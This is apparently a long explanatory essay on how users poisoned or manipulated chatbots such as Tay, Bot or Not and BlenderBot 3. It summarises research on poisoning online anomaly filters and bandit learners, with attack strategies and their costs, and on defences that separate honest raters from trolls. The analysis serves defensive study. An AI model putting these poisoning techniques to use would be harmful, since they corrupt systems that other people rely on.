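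The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space first held almost the same theory. The original post said that phrases Tay repeated entered its language system, where the bot could reuse and remix them, so the episode was a case of poisoning. At 5:25 that afternoon, the blogger added an update: "I now think that the previous paragraph is wrong." After some searching, the blogger had found no evidence that Tay later reused any text it had repeated. Tay seemed to repeat a phrase once, on command, and the trolls then spread screenshots of the result, often without the command.

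On this reading, "repeat after me" was a fixed rule that a programmer had written, perhaps for testing, and that Microsoft should have removed before release. A reader pointed out that chatbots of the 1990s had a similar feature. The blogger had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that the theory could be wrong. The theory also doesn't explain every offensive post. The Verge found that Tay had copied many of its nastiest remarks from users but had made some of its odder ones without being asked to repeat them. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

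The Gervais reply doesn't show that Tay had learned from trolls, either. The blogger thought it looked like typical output from a text generator that was trained on a large collection of writing, linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, and then put them in a sentence where they made no sense. Tay's other unprompted opinions also fit this explanation. Within 15 hours, it called feminism a "cult" and announced "i love feminism now". A bot that draws on the writing of many people who disagree would contradict itself whether or not anyone attacked it.

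In *TayAndYou*, the machine-learning researcher Smerity argued that Tay was toxic before its release. Smerity traced one of its wittier replies to an identical tweet from a month earlier and suggested that most of the replies that attracted attention, clever or offensive, were near copies of old posts. If so, Microsoft had tried and failed to clean the data, and Tay may not have learned from its users at all. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, called it a search engine, which would fit Smerity's theory, but nobody can check the claim.

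Microsoft's slogan is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Ftrain's *Meet Tay* quotes the full version, which ends "so the experience can be more personalized for you". A bot can remember one user's tastes without changing what it tells anyone else, and trolls could spoil only their own conversations with such a bot.

Good evidence of poisoning would be a distinctive phrase that trolls fed to Tay on Wednesday and that Tay later sent, unprompted, to someone else. The blogger looked for such a case and found none. The search was incomplete, because Microsoft was deleting tweets and most conversations on Kik and GroupMe were never public. It is still reasonable to conclude that Tay produced many of its worst posts by repeating text on command, and that old training data explains the known unprompted ones at least as well as learning does. MITRE's account may be correct, but the public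 record does not establish its last step, in which the abuse reached innocent users.

### What would have stopped it

The dispute matters because each explanation calls for a different defence.

| Cause | Suitable defence | Would switching off learning have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay learned from that day's users | Limit how much each user can contribute, screen messages before training on them, and keep an older version to restore | Yes |
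| Tay repeated text on command | Remove the command, or filter repeated text before posting it | No |
| Tay's original training data was offensive | Clean the data and test the bot with provocative questions before release | No |

An operator who accepts the common account and only slows or stops the learning could therefore release a bot with the same flaw. Stopping the learning also limits what a bot can discuss. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk about the weather and the day's news, which a bot with a fixed store of data could not have done, according to a Wired article preserved in the AI Incident Database.

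A check on every finished post would have helped in all three cases. Even a crude word list would have caught slurs, though not insults built from ordinary words. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst whom Ingram quotes, suggested that people could have approved Tay's posts for the first few days, even if that slowed its replies. A company of Microsoft's size could have managed the workload. Tay posted about 100 times a minute on average, so if each post took five seconds to review, nine reviewers working at once could have kept up, with more needed at busy times.

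Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) point out another advantage of reviewing posts before they appear in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. Attackers who never see the offensive output cannot tell whether their attack is working, and they lose their audience. On 23 March the trolls saw the results of each attempt almost at once and could pass on whatever worked.

### Bots that did learn abuse from users

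The evidence of learning is better for a much smaller project, an online game called Bot or Not that the programmer Anthony Garvan made in 2014. Players chatted with a random partner and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The bot learned from its earlier conversations. According to a Washington Post article that NDTV republished, the game became popular on Reddit, and Garvan tried it himself after the excitement died down. He typed a greeting, and the bot answered with a racial slur.

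Garvan read the comments about his game and found that some players had realized the bot would eventually reuse phrases it learned from people. A handful of them had then flooded it with racist messages. This is a much clearer case of poisoning than Tay, because the bot later repeated the abuse to someone who had done nothing to provoke it. The account is Garvan's own, but he knew how his system worked and had no obvious reason to make himself look careless. He partly fixed the problem by removing the slurs from the bot's material and changing the game so that it gently mocked anyone who tried to put them back.

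Another developer described a similar case in a Hacker News comment that Exploring Possibility Space reproduces. He wrote that his chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He checked its logs and traced its hostility toward Asians to a single user. He left the bot running without resetting it, to see whether it would recover. A few months later it was much less racist but still made occasional racist remarks.

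His bot seems to have recovered through dilution, which would be slow and incomplete. Suppose a new bot picks its replies at random from everything people have told it, and one hostile user supplied 500 abusive phrases out of its first 1,000. Half its replies are abusive. After other people add 50,000 harmless phrases, the abusive share is about 1%, and it keeps falling but never reaches zero. If the same user had arrived after those harmless phrases, the share would never have risen above about 1%. A bot that learns this way is therefore most vulnerable when it is new, which is also when it is likely to attract the most attention.

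Users corrupted both bots with examples instead of votes, so the offensive text was in the logs. Because Garvan's bot reused people's phrases, he could delete the offensive ones. If a developer has trained a neural network on such phrases, deleting them from the logs doesn't undo their effect on the network's weights. The developer has to restore an older version or retrain the network.

A bot can also pick up abusive language when no user means any harm. Several years before Tay, a researcher at IBM tried to teach slang to Watson, the company's question-answering system, by feeding it all of Urban Dictionary, a website where people define slang. Watson could not distinguish polite language from profanity, and the team had to remove the dictionary. The South Korean company Scatter Lab trained its chatbot Lee Luda on people's private messages and withdrew it in January 2021, after it had made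 hateful remarks about minorities. Some users had been abusing the bot, but the remarks could have come from the messages alone, so the case is poor evidence of poisoning by users.

### Why XiaoIce fared better

Microsoft had reason to expect that Tay would go well. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Millions of young people there chatted with it on their phones, often when they had lost a job or were heartbroken, according to a New York Times report quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Ars Technica reported more than 40 million conversations "apparently without major incident". Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan and had seen no attack like the one on Tay there, according to BuzzFeed News. Lee wrote that the company hoped to repeat XiaoIce's success with an American audience.

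The comparison cannot show what went wrong in America, because the two bots differed in too many ways. They had different users and platforms, and China's government restricts what people can say online. People who confide in a bot about a breakup also have little reason to corrupt it. Many of those who attacked Tay wanted screenshots to show other people, and Twitter made every success public.

XiaoIce's record was good evidence that a Microsoft chatbot could please ordinary users. It was much weaker evidence that one could withstand an attack, because 40 million friendly conversations may not include a single serious attempt to make the bot say something vile. Microsoft's user studies before Tay's launch had the same limitation because, by Lee's description, the company tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience".

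### Was the failure foreseeable?

Miller and colleagues, three computer scientists who had been writing about the ethics of such systems since 2008, argue that Microsoft should have expected trouble. They use the term "learning software" for any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers test ordinary software against a specification before releasing it, and the code then stays the same until they change it. If a user reports an error, the developers can usually trace it to a particular part of the code and fix it. With learning software, the public is already using a different program on the second day from the one the developers tested. If it runs on a neural network, the developers may also be unable to tell which part caused a bad reply.

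Miller and colleagues argue that failing to predict a particular attack is no excuse. Microsoft may not have known that people would use "repeat after me" to make Tay deny the Holocaust, but in their view it should have known that Tay would behave in ways nobody had predicted, and prepared for that before the launch instead of only reacting afterwards by taking the bot down. They also question whether Microsoft was responding to the tweets or to the public's complaints about them, since it is unclear how closely anyone at the company was watching.

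This argument assumes that Tay was learning software in their sense. If Smerity is right that Tay never learned from its users, the program did not change after release, and Microsoft's failure was an ordinary lapse in testing. That would hardly excuse the company, but it would make Tay a poor example of the special dangers of software that learns.

They recommend that a bot do its early learning in a controlled setting, with volunteers and limits on what it takes in. They also want regulators to create something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people, because Microsoft was in effect experimenting on the public. Their other recommendations are that developers be open about what they don't know about their system, test and filter it more than they would other software, and wait longer before releasing it.

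The demand for openness looks especially reasonable in hindsight, since ten years later outsiders still cannot tell which defence Tay lacked. The controlled setting is a less convincing safeguard. Volunteers in a study will probably behave much like the people in Microsoft's own user studies, and a bot that behaves well among them may still go wrong among strangers who want it to. Miller and colleagues also suggest that Tay could have judged the credibility of the people it learned from. Resnick and Sami had designed something similar for recommendation systems, and Meta's researchers later tried a version of it for the chatbot BlenderBot 3.

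Lee argued in defence that a company cannot fully predict how people will misuse a system "without learning from mistakes". There is some truth to this, because a crowd searches for weaknesses differently from a test group. Suppose one user in a thousand would happen to try the words "repeat after me". A study with 100 participants would have less than a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while 5,000 trolls would find it more than 99% of the time. Only one troll has to find it and can then tell the others, and on 4chan instructions were available within five minutes.

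The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Ftrain quotes, argued at the time that a bot that people can teach to be racist has a design flaw, and that Microsoft should have expected harassment on Twitter, given the site's history. Pranksters had embarrassed Coca-Cola through its automated Twitter account the year before. Bot or Not was a closer precedent, but Garvan described what had happened to it only after Tay's launch, so Microsoft could not have learned from his mistake.

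The strength of Lee's excuse depends on what went wrong. If "repeat after me" was a rule written by a Microsoft programmer, the company could have found it in a list of the bot's commands, without a crowd of users. Testers would also have found offensive training data before release if they had asked enough provocative questions. The excuse is strongest if Tay learned from its attackers, because a short study with friendly participants would not reproduce hours of coordinated abuse. But a handful of people corrupted Bot or Not, and one person corrupted the bot described on Hacker News, so even then Microsoft could have asked a few employees to spend a day telling Tay the worst things they could think of, and then checked what it said to everyone else.

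## The mathematics of steering a learner step by step, 2010 to 2020

Between 2010 and 2020, researchers calculated how many hostile messages it takes to corrupt a learner, and whether the damage levels off, for learners much simpler than a chatbot. Nobody could do this for a system as complicated as Tay. A day of hostile testing could have shown Microsoft whether its employees could corrupt Tay, but it would not have answered these general questions. Some researchers studied a filter that keeps adjusting its definition of "normal" to the data it accepts. Others studied a program that chooses among options by the rewards they have produced, which is the closest simple model of a generator driven by votes.

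### A filter that follows its own average

Security software often uses centroid anomaly detection to find unusual network traffic. This method turns each web request into a list of numbers, treats the list as a point in space, and averages all the points to find their centre. It rejects any new point further than a fixed radius *r* from the centre. Normal traffic changes with the time of day and the programs people run, so the filter updates its centre with each point it accepts. A platform would have the same kind of filter if it screened users' messages before training on them and updated the screen in the same way.

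Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, studied an attacker who wants such a filter to accept one harmful request that lies outside its radius. The filter would reject that request and learn nothing from it, so the attacker instead sends points just inside the edge, on the side facing the target. When the filter accepts the first point, its centre and edge move slightly toward the target, and the attacker can place the next point a little further out.

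Suppose the filter moves its centre 1/1,000 of the way toward each accepted point. An attack point at distance *r*, the filter's radius, moves the centre by *r*/1,000. The next attack point, placed *r* from the new centre, moves it by the same amount, so moving the centre by 5*r* takes 5,000 points. With a step of 1/*n*, *i* attack points move the centre by *i*/*n* radii, and no other choice of points moves it further.

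A filter that remembers everything is much harder to move. If it starts with *n* = 1,000 honest points and averages over its whole history, the first attack point has a weight of 1/1,001, the next 1/1,002, and so on. The shift in radii after *i* attack points is

1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To shift the centre by *D* radii, the attacker needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, which for 5*r* is about 147,000.

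| Shift of the centre | Attack points, fixed step of 1/1,000 | Attack points, full memory from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1*r* | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| 2*r* | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| 5*r* | 5,000 | 147,000 |
| 10*r* | 10,000 | 22 million |

Nelson, who worked on the spam filter experiments, and Joseph had proved this exponential growth in 2006. Dilution is most effective here because each new point counts for less than the one before. But a filter trained on a million points adapts to a real change in traffic just as slowly as it does to an attack, which defeats the purpose of updating it. The protection is also proportional to *n*, so a new filter has very little. If a filter starts with 10 honest points, an attacker needs only about 1,550 points to shift it by 5*r*.

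A filter can also store a fixed number of points and discard the oldest one, or a random one, whenever it accepts a new one. Neither rule makes the attack any harder. In simulations of a third rule, which discards the stored point most similar to the new one, the number of points an attacker needed still grew only in proportion to the distance the filter had to move, even though the attacker's points should mostly replace each other. When each point had 100 coordinates, this filter moved even faster than the one with the fixed step.

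The attack also worked on real data. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) used web requests recorded at a Fraunhofer research institute and 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. They trained a filter on 250 normal requests and, at each update, had it discard the stored request most similar to the new one. The attacker got every exploit accepted after replacing 2% to 35% of the stored requests, or roughly 5 to 88. The centre moved at about half the rate that theory predicts for a fixed step, partly because an attacker has to construct real strings of bytes and cannot place a point at any location they choose. The attacks were short because the exploits already looked fairly normal. In a related test with 1,000 training requests, they lay only 0.06*r* to 0.18*r* outside the edge.

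### How honest data limits the drift

In those calculations the attacker supplied all the new data. On a working system, honest data keeps arriving and pulls the centre back.

Suppose a share *v* of the arriving points comes from the attacker and the rest are honest points that average out at the original centre. Once the centre has shifted by *D* radii, each attack point pushes it forward by *r*/*n*. An honest point lies *D* radii behind the centre on average, so it pulls the centre back by *D* × *r*/*n*. The average change per arrival is

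(*r*/*n*) × [*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*]

This is zero when *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*), so the drift stops there. An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can shift the centre by about 0.11*r*, and one who supplies half can shift it by *r*, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov proved that the average shift never exceeds this limit, and that random variation around that average becomes negligible for a long attack on a filter with a small step.

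The filter approaches its limit fairly quickly. With a step of 1/1,000 and a 10% share, the centre covers half the distance in about 770 arrivals and 95% of it in about 3,300, of which only 330 are the attacker's. A filter that keeps all past data has the same limit, because the push and pull still balance at the same place, but its steps get smaller, so covering 95% of the distance takes about 27,000 arrivals. A long memory therefore gives the operator time to notice an attack, but the attacker's share of the data determines how far the attack can go. This may not hold for language models, since experiments in 2025 found that a near-constant number of poisoned samples could be enough to poison them however much clean data there was.

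Rearranged, the formula gives *D*/(1 + *D*) as the share of traffic an attacker needs to achieve a shift of *D*. For the 20 exploits, this share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, and simulations agreed closely. The exploit with a predicted share of 15.2% succeeded when the attacker sent 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%, while the one with a predicted share of 5.5% succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%. One sentence in the 2012 paper reverses the inequality, implying that an attack fails when its target is close. The theorem and the experiments both show that an attack fails when its target lies too far outside the edge.

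Kloft and Laskov consider such shares very hard to obtain on a busy website. An attacker can obtain them much more easily in votes, because honest users vote so rarely. At the voting rate Han and colleagues reported for Meta AI, an attacker who votes on every reply they receive could supply 10% of the votes while receiving only one reply in 9,000.

### When the filter starts rejecting honest points

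The limit of *v*/(1 − *v*) holds only if the filter accepts every honest point, however far its centre has moved. A real filter rejects honest points outside its radius, starting with those on the side away from the attacker, which would have pulled the centre back hardest. Without them, the centre moves further and the filter rejects even more honest points.

Suppose, for example, that all points lie on a line, with the honest ones spread evenly up to *r* on either side of the original centre. When the centre has shifted by *D* radii, the filter rejects a fraction *D*/2 of the honest points, and those it accepts lie on average only *D*/2 radii behind the centre. Their pull falls from *D* to (1 − *D*/2) × *D*/2, which is never more than a quarter. An attacker with 10% of the data therefore shifts the centre by 0.25*r* instead of 0.11*r*. If the attacker's share is above 20%, the push always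 exceeds the pull, so the centre keeps drifting indefinitely.

Real data usually clusters more tightly around its centre, so a filter would reject fewer honest points at first and the effect would be smaller. Still, the figure of *r* for an attacker with half the data is unreliable, because a filter that had moved that far would be rejecting many honest points. Beyond 2*r* it would reject all of them and could not recover by itself. The same is true of the filter with full memory, although it takes much longer to move that far.

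A filter in this state raises a great many false alarms, and Kloft and Laskov based their defence on that. The operator tracks the share of honest points that the filter rejects. If it exceeds a cap α, the operator restores a safe earlier version and switches off the updates. The average shift then cannot exceed

(*v* + α(1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *v*)(1 − α))

radii. With 10% hostile data and a cap of 0.5%, the limit is 0.117*r*, barely above the original 0.111*r*. The formula follows from counting the most that the missing honest points could have contributed, and it also assumes that honest data is symmetrical along the direction of the attack. In tests on the web traffic, a cap of 0.5% was high enough not to interrupt normal operation.

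To measure false alarms, an operator has to know that some of the rejected points are honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate. On a social platform, somebody would also have to check a sample by hand, because the held-back data would include trolls' messages too. Attackers who only want to stop a system from learning can also exploit the cap by trying to push false alarms over it.

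### Choosing by reward

A generator that learns from votes has to find out which of its outputs people like, but it gets votes only on the outputs it shows. Mathematicians study this problem as the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, or arms, and observes only that option's reward. News sites and advertisers use bandit algorithms to choose what to display. For a chatbot, the options might be a few styles of reply, with users' votes as the reward.

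The learner must sometimes try options that look inferior, in case early results were misleading. A simple algorithm called ε-greedy usually picks the option with the highest average reward and occasionally picks one at random. Designers often make random picks rarer over time, with a probability proportional to 1/*t* in round *t*. Another popular algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each option's average reward, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less.

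*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) places an attacker between the users and the learner. The attacker sees every choice and reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to keep choosing one inferior option, the target. It never changes the target's rewards, but whenever the learner tries a better option, it lowers that reward just enough to keep the option's average safely below the target's. The attacker doesn't need to know the true averages, because it can estimate them along the way, with a margin for chance error.

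Once the better options look bad, the learner seldom tries them, so the attacker seldom has to do anything. If the probability of a random pick in round *t* is 1/*t*, the expected number of random picks in *T* rounds is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*T*, which is roughly ln *T* + 0.6. That makes about 10 in 10,000 rounds and 14 in a million. With two options, about half of these picks fall on the better one. Apart from constants and very slowly growing factors, the total tampering needed against ε-greedy is at most

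(sum of the gaps) × log *T* + σ*K*√(log *T*)

where a gap is how much better an option is than the target, *K* is the number of options and σ measures the random variation in rewards. In a simulation with two options and 10,000 rounds, the learner chose the inferior one 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Against UCB, over 10 million rounds, the attack failed to get the target chosen only twice. Without the attack, UCB chose the target 156 times.

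These results are about lowering the rewards of the target's rivals, which corresponds to hostile downvoting. Adversarial upvoting instead raises the target's rewards, and Jun and colleagues note that this requires a far larger total change to rewards. If it succeeds, the learner chooses the target in nearly every round, so the attacker must also raise the reward in nearly every round. Suppose users like 60% of one kind of reply and 40% of another, and the attacker wants the second kind to win over a million rounds. Lowering the first kind's score takes about seven interventions averaging 0.2 each, plus a margin for luck that may be several times larger. Raising the second kind's score by 0.2 each time takes about 200,000 units of reward. The logarithmic result therefore isn't evidence that a little upvoting is enough. If anything, it points to a risk in systems that stop producing whatever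 gets a few bad scores.

An ordinary user can only add votes, and so has much less power than this attacker, who can rewrite other people's. Jun and colleagues had in mind large systems that collect choices and rewards in separate modules, so their attacker is more like someone who has broken into the data pipeline. In the example with 60% and 40%, trolls who upvote every reply of the second kind need a third of the votes on it to raise its average to 60%. Trolls who instead downvote every reply of the first kind need a third of the votes on that kind to lower its average to 40%. If they do both, they need only a sixth of the votes on each. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) belongs to a later line of research on attackers who insert false data, which is closer to what a troll can do.

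The attack also depends on the attacker being able to subtract any amount from a reward. A vote has a fixed range, and Jun and colleagues left that case to later work. The total subtracted stays small only if the learner's random picks become rarer over time, but a language model normally samples its replies and never stops trying alternatives altogether. If a learner with two options made 1% of its picks at random forever, it would try the better one about 5,000 times in a million rounds, and the total the attacker had to subtract would again grow in proportion to time.

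### How much tampering a learner can tolerate

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, looked for bandit algorithms that withstand a limited amount of tampering. In one of their examples, click fraud, a bot keeps making searches that bring up a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so the advertisement looks unpopular. This is a way to carry out the downvoting attack without breaking into the system.

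They measure the attack by its total corruption, *C*, which is the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round, added up over all rounds. If rewards are always between 0 and 1, *C* is at most the number of rounds with tampering. They measure the damage by regret, the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best option.

The starting point is an algorithm that tries all the options in turn and permanently drops one when its average is too low for bad luck to explain. Because it makes its most important decisions early, an attacker can get the best option dropped by corrupting the first few rounds, a number that grows only with log *T*. Honest votes cannot bring that option back, because users never see it again.

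If the learner knows *C*, the repair is simple. Tampering that adds up to *C* cannot move the average of *n* rewards by more than *C*/*n*, so the learner adds *C*/*n* to its margin of error before dropping anything. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, it keeps the best option and drops an inferior one after at most

(36 ln(2*KT*/δ) + 6*C*) / Δ²

tries, where Δ is the gap between the two. Take two options with a gap of 0.2, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure. The learner may show the inferior option about 17,800 times if it allows for no corruption, and about 32,800 times if it allows for 100 units. Each unit adds up to 150 showings. With a gap of 0.1 it would add up to 600, so options of similar quality are much harder to protect.

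This learner's caution makes it perform worse even when nobody attacks. Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of that loss by running two copies of the algorithm. The fast copy uses ordinary margins and handles most rounds. The slow copy handles a random fraction 1/*C* of the rounds, so it encounters only about one unit of corruption on average. When the slow copy drops an option, the fast copy must drop it too. Because *C* is usually unknown, they extend this to about log *T* copies, each active half as often as the one before. The slower copies later correct the early decisions made by the fastest ones.

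The learner's regret then grows in proportion to *C*, apart from logarithmic factors. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that any learner whose regret grows only logarithmically on clean data must, in some cases, lose an amount proportional to *C*. A small example shows why such a loss is unavoidable. Suppose one option always earns 1 and the other 0, but the attacker makes them look identical for the first *C* rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses *C*/2 on average.

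The logarithmic factors matter in practice. For two options with a gap of 0.2, a million rounds and *C* = 100, the regret bound that holds with 99% probability is about 367,000 if its unstated constant is 1. Choosing the wrong option every time would give a regret of only 200,000, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The corresponding bound for expected performance is about 15,500, which is more useful. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) improved on these bounds. According to *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025), other researchers have since extended the approach to learners that compare options in pairs, which is also how developers often collect preference data.

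A larger difficulty for a social platform is that *C* must stay small relative to the number of rounds. If 1% of the votes are hostile, *C* can reach 10,000 in a million rounds. The guarantee allows up to 150 extra showings per unit of *C*, so the learner could then show the inferior option every time and still satisfy it. These algorithms protect against a burst of false votes but not against a small, persistent group of trolls. They might work better with something like Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, which caps the harm fake accounts can do.

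The order of events also differs on a platform. Lykouris and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the probability of each option but must decide how to tamper before the learner makes its random choice, which is why the slow copy encounters so little corruption. Users vote on a reply after seeing it, so the proof does not directly apply to trolls.

An older family of bandit algorithms allows for an opponent who sets the rewards in every round. An attacker cannot mislead these algorithms by corrupting a few early rounds, but their regret on uncorrupted data can grow with the square root of *T* instead of its logarithm. Jun and colleagues point out that these algorithms' guarantees also treat the reward the learner receives as the one it should maximise. If trolls cast most of the votes, such an algorithm has low regret when it gives the trolls what they want.

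### Choosing when to strike

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker corrupts a fixed dataset before training begins. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, began a systematic study of attacks on training data that arrives in a stream. They framed the attack as an optimisation problem and tested three ways of solving it. The attacker's best timing depends on whether the attack is judged by the model's state at the end of training or by its performance throughout. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) calls the first kind of attack semi-online and the second fully online.

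Suppose the drifting filter has a step of 1/1,000 and an attacker controls 300 of the next 10,000 points. If the attacker spreads them evenly, they make up 3% of the data and hold the centre about 0.03*r* from its original position. If the attacker saves all 300 for the end, the final shift is 0.3*r*, ten times as large. The same burst does little harm in a fully online setting, because the filter behaves normally for 97% of the time.

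An operator who collects votes all week and releases a new model every Sunday night is in the semi-online setting, and trolls who know the schedule can save their votes for Sunday. To counter this, the operator could release at unpredictable times or average several versions of the model. If the system keeps learning after the burst of troll votes, honest data gradually repairs the damage. The filter loses half its shift after about 700 honest points, provided it still accepts them.

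*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treats the attack as a control problem. The attacker steers the model's settings by changing training items as they arrive, while the honest data still to come will also shift those settings. The attacker has to weigh the effort of each change against its effect on everything that follows. Unlike the attacker in many earlier studies, this one knows neither the future data nor the process that generates it.

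Zhang and colleagues tried two standard methods from control engineering and AI. In model predictive control, the attacker plans several steps ahead using a guess about the future, takes the first step, sees what data arrives and plans again. In deep reinforcement learning, the attacker trains a neural network by trial and error to choose the changes. Both methods produced attacks nearly as good as the best possible ones, on tasks with and without labelled examples. They also proved an upper limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing where the data comes from. Keeping the training data secret is therefore unlikely to protect an operator much on its own. However, the attacker in this study can alter the current training item even when someone else supplied it, which a chatbot user cannot do.

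Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed four standard defences against a powerful attacker and worked out when each one resists or allows rapid poisoning. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, they found that the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was. The bandit results also depend on this. A wide gap between good and bad options forces the attacker in Jun and colleagues' work to alter the rewards more, and it reduces the harm from each unit of corruption in Lykouris and colleagues' formula. A generator should therefore be easiest to corrupt on questions where honest users barely prefer one answer to another.

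### Honest users who react

The filter and bandit formulas assume that honest data stays the same whatever the attacker does. On a social platform, honest people see the results of the attack and respond to them. Some follow a false upvote, as in the experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor. If votes on a chatbot's replies were visible, some honest people would vote the same way as the attacker, and the drift could exceed *v*/(1 − *v*). Open abuse might instead reduce the drift, if it provokes people who rarely vote into voting against it. The formulas include neither response, so they may underestimate or overestimate the drift.

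The bandit models also treat each option separately, so a vote for one has no effect on the average of another. A language model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so upvotes for one insult can make similar insults more common. An attacker can spread votes over many variants without making any one conspicuous. Honest feedback also carries over to similar outputs, so it is unclear whether attackers or honest users gain more.

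The models probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, by assuming a well-informed attacker. Kloft and Laskov let the attacker know exactly where the filter's centre is, following the principle in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Trolls have to infer a chatbot's state from its replies and will waste some effort. But the operator's lack of knowledge is harder to overcome, because the formulas require the hostile share *v* or the total corruption *C*, and an operator who sees only a list of votes knows neither.

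## Separating helpers from trolls in chatbot feedback, 2022 to 2023

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website, partly to study how a system could learn from the public when some users were hostile. Meta's researchers could not know in advance what share of users would be hostile, so they tried to infer it from behaviour. They called people who gave honest feedback helpers and people who gave hostile or careless feedback trolls, and looked for ways to tell the two apart.

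### Why Meta wanted the public

Most chatbots of the time learned from conversations produced by paid workers. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that this data was expensive and reflected the workers' instructions more than real users' interests. A public website would supply conversations on whatever people wanted to discuss, and Meta promised to release them to other researchers.

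Adults in the United States could use the bot if they agreed, among other things, not to deliberately provoke it into making offensive statements. They could rate any reply thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs down, a menu let them mark the reply as off topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or bad in some other way. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Shuster and colleagues described this as continual learning, but they trained the model in large successive batches. Trolls therefore couldn't change the bot overnight, as many people believed they had done with Tay. A filter combining a trained classifier with a keyword list checked each user's message and each reply. If it flagged either one, the bot changed the subject.

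Meyer (2022), in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, reported that BlenderBot 3 became offensive anyway, almost as soon as it went public, and was occasionally antisemitic. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demo as a necessary step toward more robust systems. In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), she wrote that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations and that participants had flagged 0.11% of replies as inappropriate. Meta had not yet trained the bot on any of those conversations, so its new users could not have poisoned it.

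The users were ruder than the bot. Paid raters judged 31% of a sample of human messages to be poor, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. Shuster and colleagues also found that people who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another. If trolls tend to repeat their behavior, an operator can use a user's other messages to help judge any one of them.

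The votes were less alarming. Raters agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The first figure slightly understates agreement on likes, because Shuster and colleagues counted a reply as disliked if even one of three raters disliked it. Some of the disagreement could have come from trolls, but people often disagree honestly about whether a chatbot's reply is good.

### Simulated trolls

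To test defences, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) needed data in which they knew who the trolls were. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, they built a benchmark called SafetyMix from 30,000 messages that paid workers had written for an earlier study. Half were ordinary messages, and half were attempts to fool a classifier, for example with insults that contained no swear words. All 30,000 already had reliable labels, and about 10% were unsafe.

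Ju and colleagues assigned the messages to imaginary users, about ten messages each, and changed some of the labels to imitate trolls. They tested six kinds:

- Standard trolls send ordinary messages and give 80% of them the wrong label.
- Master trolls do the same with messages that are hard to classify.
- Lazy trolls label 80% of their messages at random, so about half of those labels are right by luck.
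- Safe trolls call everything safe.
- Unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only unsafe messages that are hard to spot, and call them all safe.

In each test, half the users were helpers and half were trolls of one kind. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages into safe and unsafe, using just 200 messages for training and 24 for deciding when to stop training and which settings to use (validation). They kept the sets small because the task would otherwise have been too easy. A training set therefore represented about 20 people, and with standard trolls about 80 of its 200 labels were wrong. This mixture is far worse than most platforms would face, although an attacker could approach it where honest users rarely vote.

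They then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled ordinary messages. They weighted mistakes on safe and unsafe messages equally in the error rates, so random guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

### Checking users against one another

The defences have no list of correct answers to consult. Most of them instead check each label against a model trained on other people's labels and on other messages by the same person. The basic version works as follows:

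1. Divide the training messages into several parts, called folds. In the instructions on the project's website, Ju and colleagues use three.
2. For each fold, train a classifier on the other folds, then use it to predict the labels in the fold it has not seen. A classifier that had trained on a false label might simply have memorised it.
3. Wherever the prediction and the user's label disagree, remove the message.
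4. Train another classifier on the remaining messages and use it to clean the validation set in the same way.
5. Train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

A variant of step 3 keeps the message and flips its label. Another method, soft bootstrapping, keeps every message but trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own current prediction. This reduces the influence of labels to which the classifier assigns a low probability.

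These methods assess one message at a time. Ju and colleagues also calculated how often each user's labels disagreed with the predictions. User removal discards everything from anyone whose disagreement rate exceeds a threshold, including the correct labels that even a standard troll supplies 20% of the time. The combined method discards everything from the worst users, then removes individual suspicious messages from everyone else. Its threshold for removing users can be more lenient, because the second step removes some of the bad feedback that the first leaves in.

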